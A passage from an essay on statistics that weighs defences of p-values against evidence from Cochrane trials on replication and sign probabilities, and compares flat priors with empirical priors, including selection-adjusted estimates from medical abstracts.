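Defenders of significance tests deny that any of this counts against p-values. *Modest replication probabilities of p-values* (2025), a post on Deborah Mayo's blog, reprints parts of a letter by Stephen Senn, also an author of the 2020 paper. Senn was replying to Steven Goodman, who had calculated that, under a flat prior, if a trial gives p = 0.05, an identical second trial has only a 50% chance of being significant. Goodman took this as a sign that p-values overstate the evidence.

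Senn answered that a 50% chance of another significant result is desirable. If one significant result made another almost certain, a trial not yet run would provide nearly as much evidence as a completed one. He added that people who expect the next p-value to be smaller must have a prior belief that makes the current one look too pessimistic.

This defence of the 50% is convincing, but in the Cochrane trials the chance of a second significant result in the same direction after z = 1.96 is only about 29%. Senn's reasoning also implies that if we expect the next p-value to be larger, we must have background knowledge that makes the present one look too optimistic. The Cochrane results provide such knowledge for a typical trial.

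In a comment on the post, Huw Llewelyn defends the flat-prior probability. He argues that after a one-sided p-value of 0.025, an enormous replication would find an effect with the same sign with probability 0.975, and he says his argument avoids improper flat priors by dividing the scale into discrete steps. But an infinitely large replication would reveal the true direction, which matches the original estimate in about 93% of Cochrane trials with z = 1.96. A probability of 0.975 therefore requires an assumption that has the same effect as a flat prior.

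In a footnote to *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (2026), Mayo mocks researchers who invent a "superpopulation of treatments", treat the one being studied as a random draw from it, and then blame p-values when the probabilities don't hold. She is right that the definition of a p-value involves no other treatments, so the Cochrane results can't show that a correctly calculated p-value is wrong. But they do count against the flat-prior posterior, which is a statement about how probable a treatment's effect is.

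### Does a new trial resemble the archive?

Mayo's objection also applies to the corrected probabilities, which treat a new trial as a random draw from the same population as the trials in the database. Slides for a 2024 talk by van Zwet, Schwab and colleagues, *A New Look at P-values for RCTs*, list this assumption among "three thorny issues". The Cochrane Database isn't a random sample of all trials, since a trial usually gets in because someone decided to review that treatment. Doctors also always know something that sets a trial apart, such as the disease, the drug or the sponsor.

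The 2020 paper acknowledges that both sides may object. A frequentist may prefer to imagine endless repetitions of the same trial, while a Bayesian may want a prior based on more than "some very broad average". The paper suggests that someone with reason to be optimistic about a treatment can use the Cochrane figure as a lower bound on the probability of success, and someone with reason to be pessimistic can use it as an upper bound.

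The probability depends on which archive of trials the prior is based on. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2020) used only 178 Cochrane trials, all late-stage comparisons of a treatment with a placebo. True effects were larger in these trials, presumably because treatments that reach this stage have already shown some promise. At z = 1.96, the chance that the estimate had the wrong sign was about 3%, close to the flat-prior figure. This distribution would give EOLIA a 94% probability of benefit, though EOLIA had no placebo group and tested a procedure that specialists had argued about for years. For the study of attractive parents, the full Cochrane prior would give a probability of about 82%, which is far too high compared with the 60% Gelman suggests.

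An archive also leaves out trials that nobody published. If these mostly had small z-values, the fitted distribution of true effects is too wide and even the corrected probabilities are too high. These probabilities are also too high if some treatments have exactly no effect, because then neither direction is right. We can't tell from the z-values whether an effect is zero or just very small.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, studied 326,060 z-values from the abstracts of medical papers, where significant results were at least several times as likely to appear as non-significant ones. To account for the missing results, they used only z-values of 2.1 or more in absolute value, assuming that above this point a larger z-value doesn't make publication more likely. They then worked out which distributions of true effects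 could have produced these z-values.

They applied this to a trial of a treatment to clear the bacterium MRSA from people who carry it. The two-sided p-value was 0.03 and the z-value was 2.22 in size, so a flat prior gives a probability of 0.987 that the estimate has the right direction. Their 95% confidence intervals for this probability depend on what they assume about the true effects:

| Assumed distribution of true effects | Probability of the right direction |
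| --- | --- |
| mixture of normal curves centred on zero | 0.939 to 0.961 |
| any shape with a single peak at zero | 0.907 to 0.975 |
| any smooth or irregular shape with a density | 0.851 to 0.999 |

The four curves from the Cochrane trials give 0.95 for the same z-value, which agrees well with the first row even though the two collections are missing results in very different ways. The flat-prior figure of 0.987 is too high under either of the first two assumptions but not under the third. With the smaller z-values removed, the abstracts are compatible with small true effects being rare, in which case an estimate 2.22 standard errors from zero would nearly always have the right direction. The Cochrane trials provide better evidence on this point because 71% of them had p-values above 0.05.
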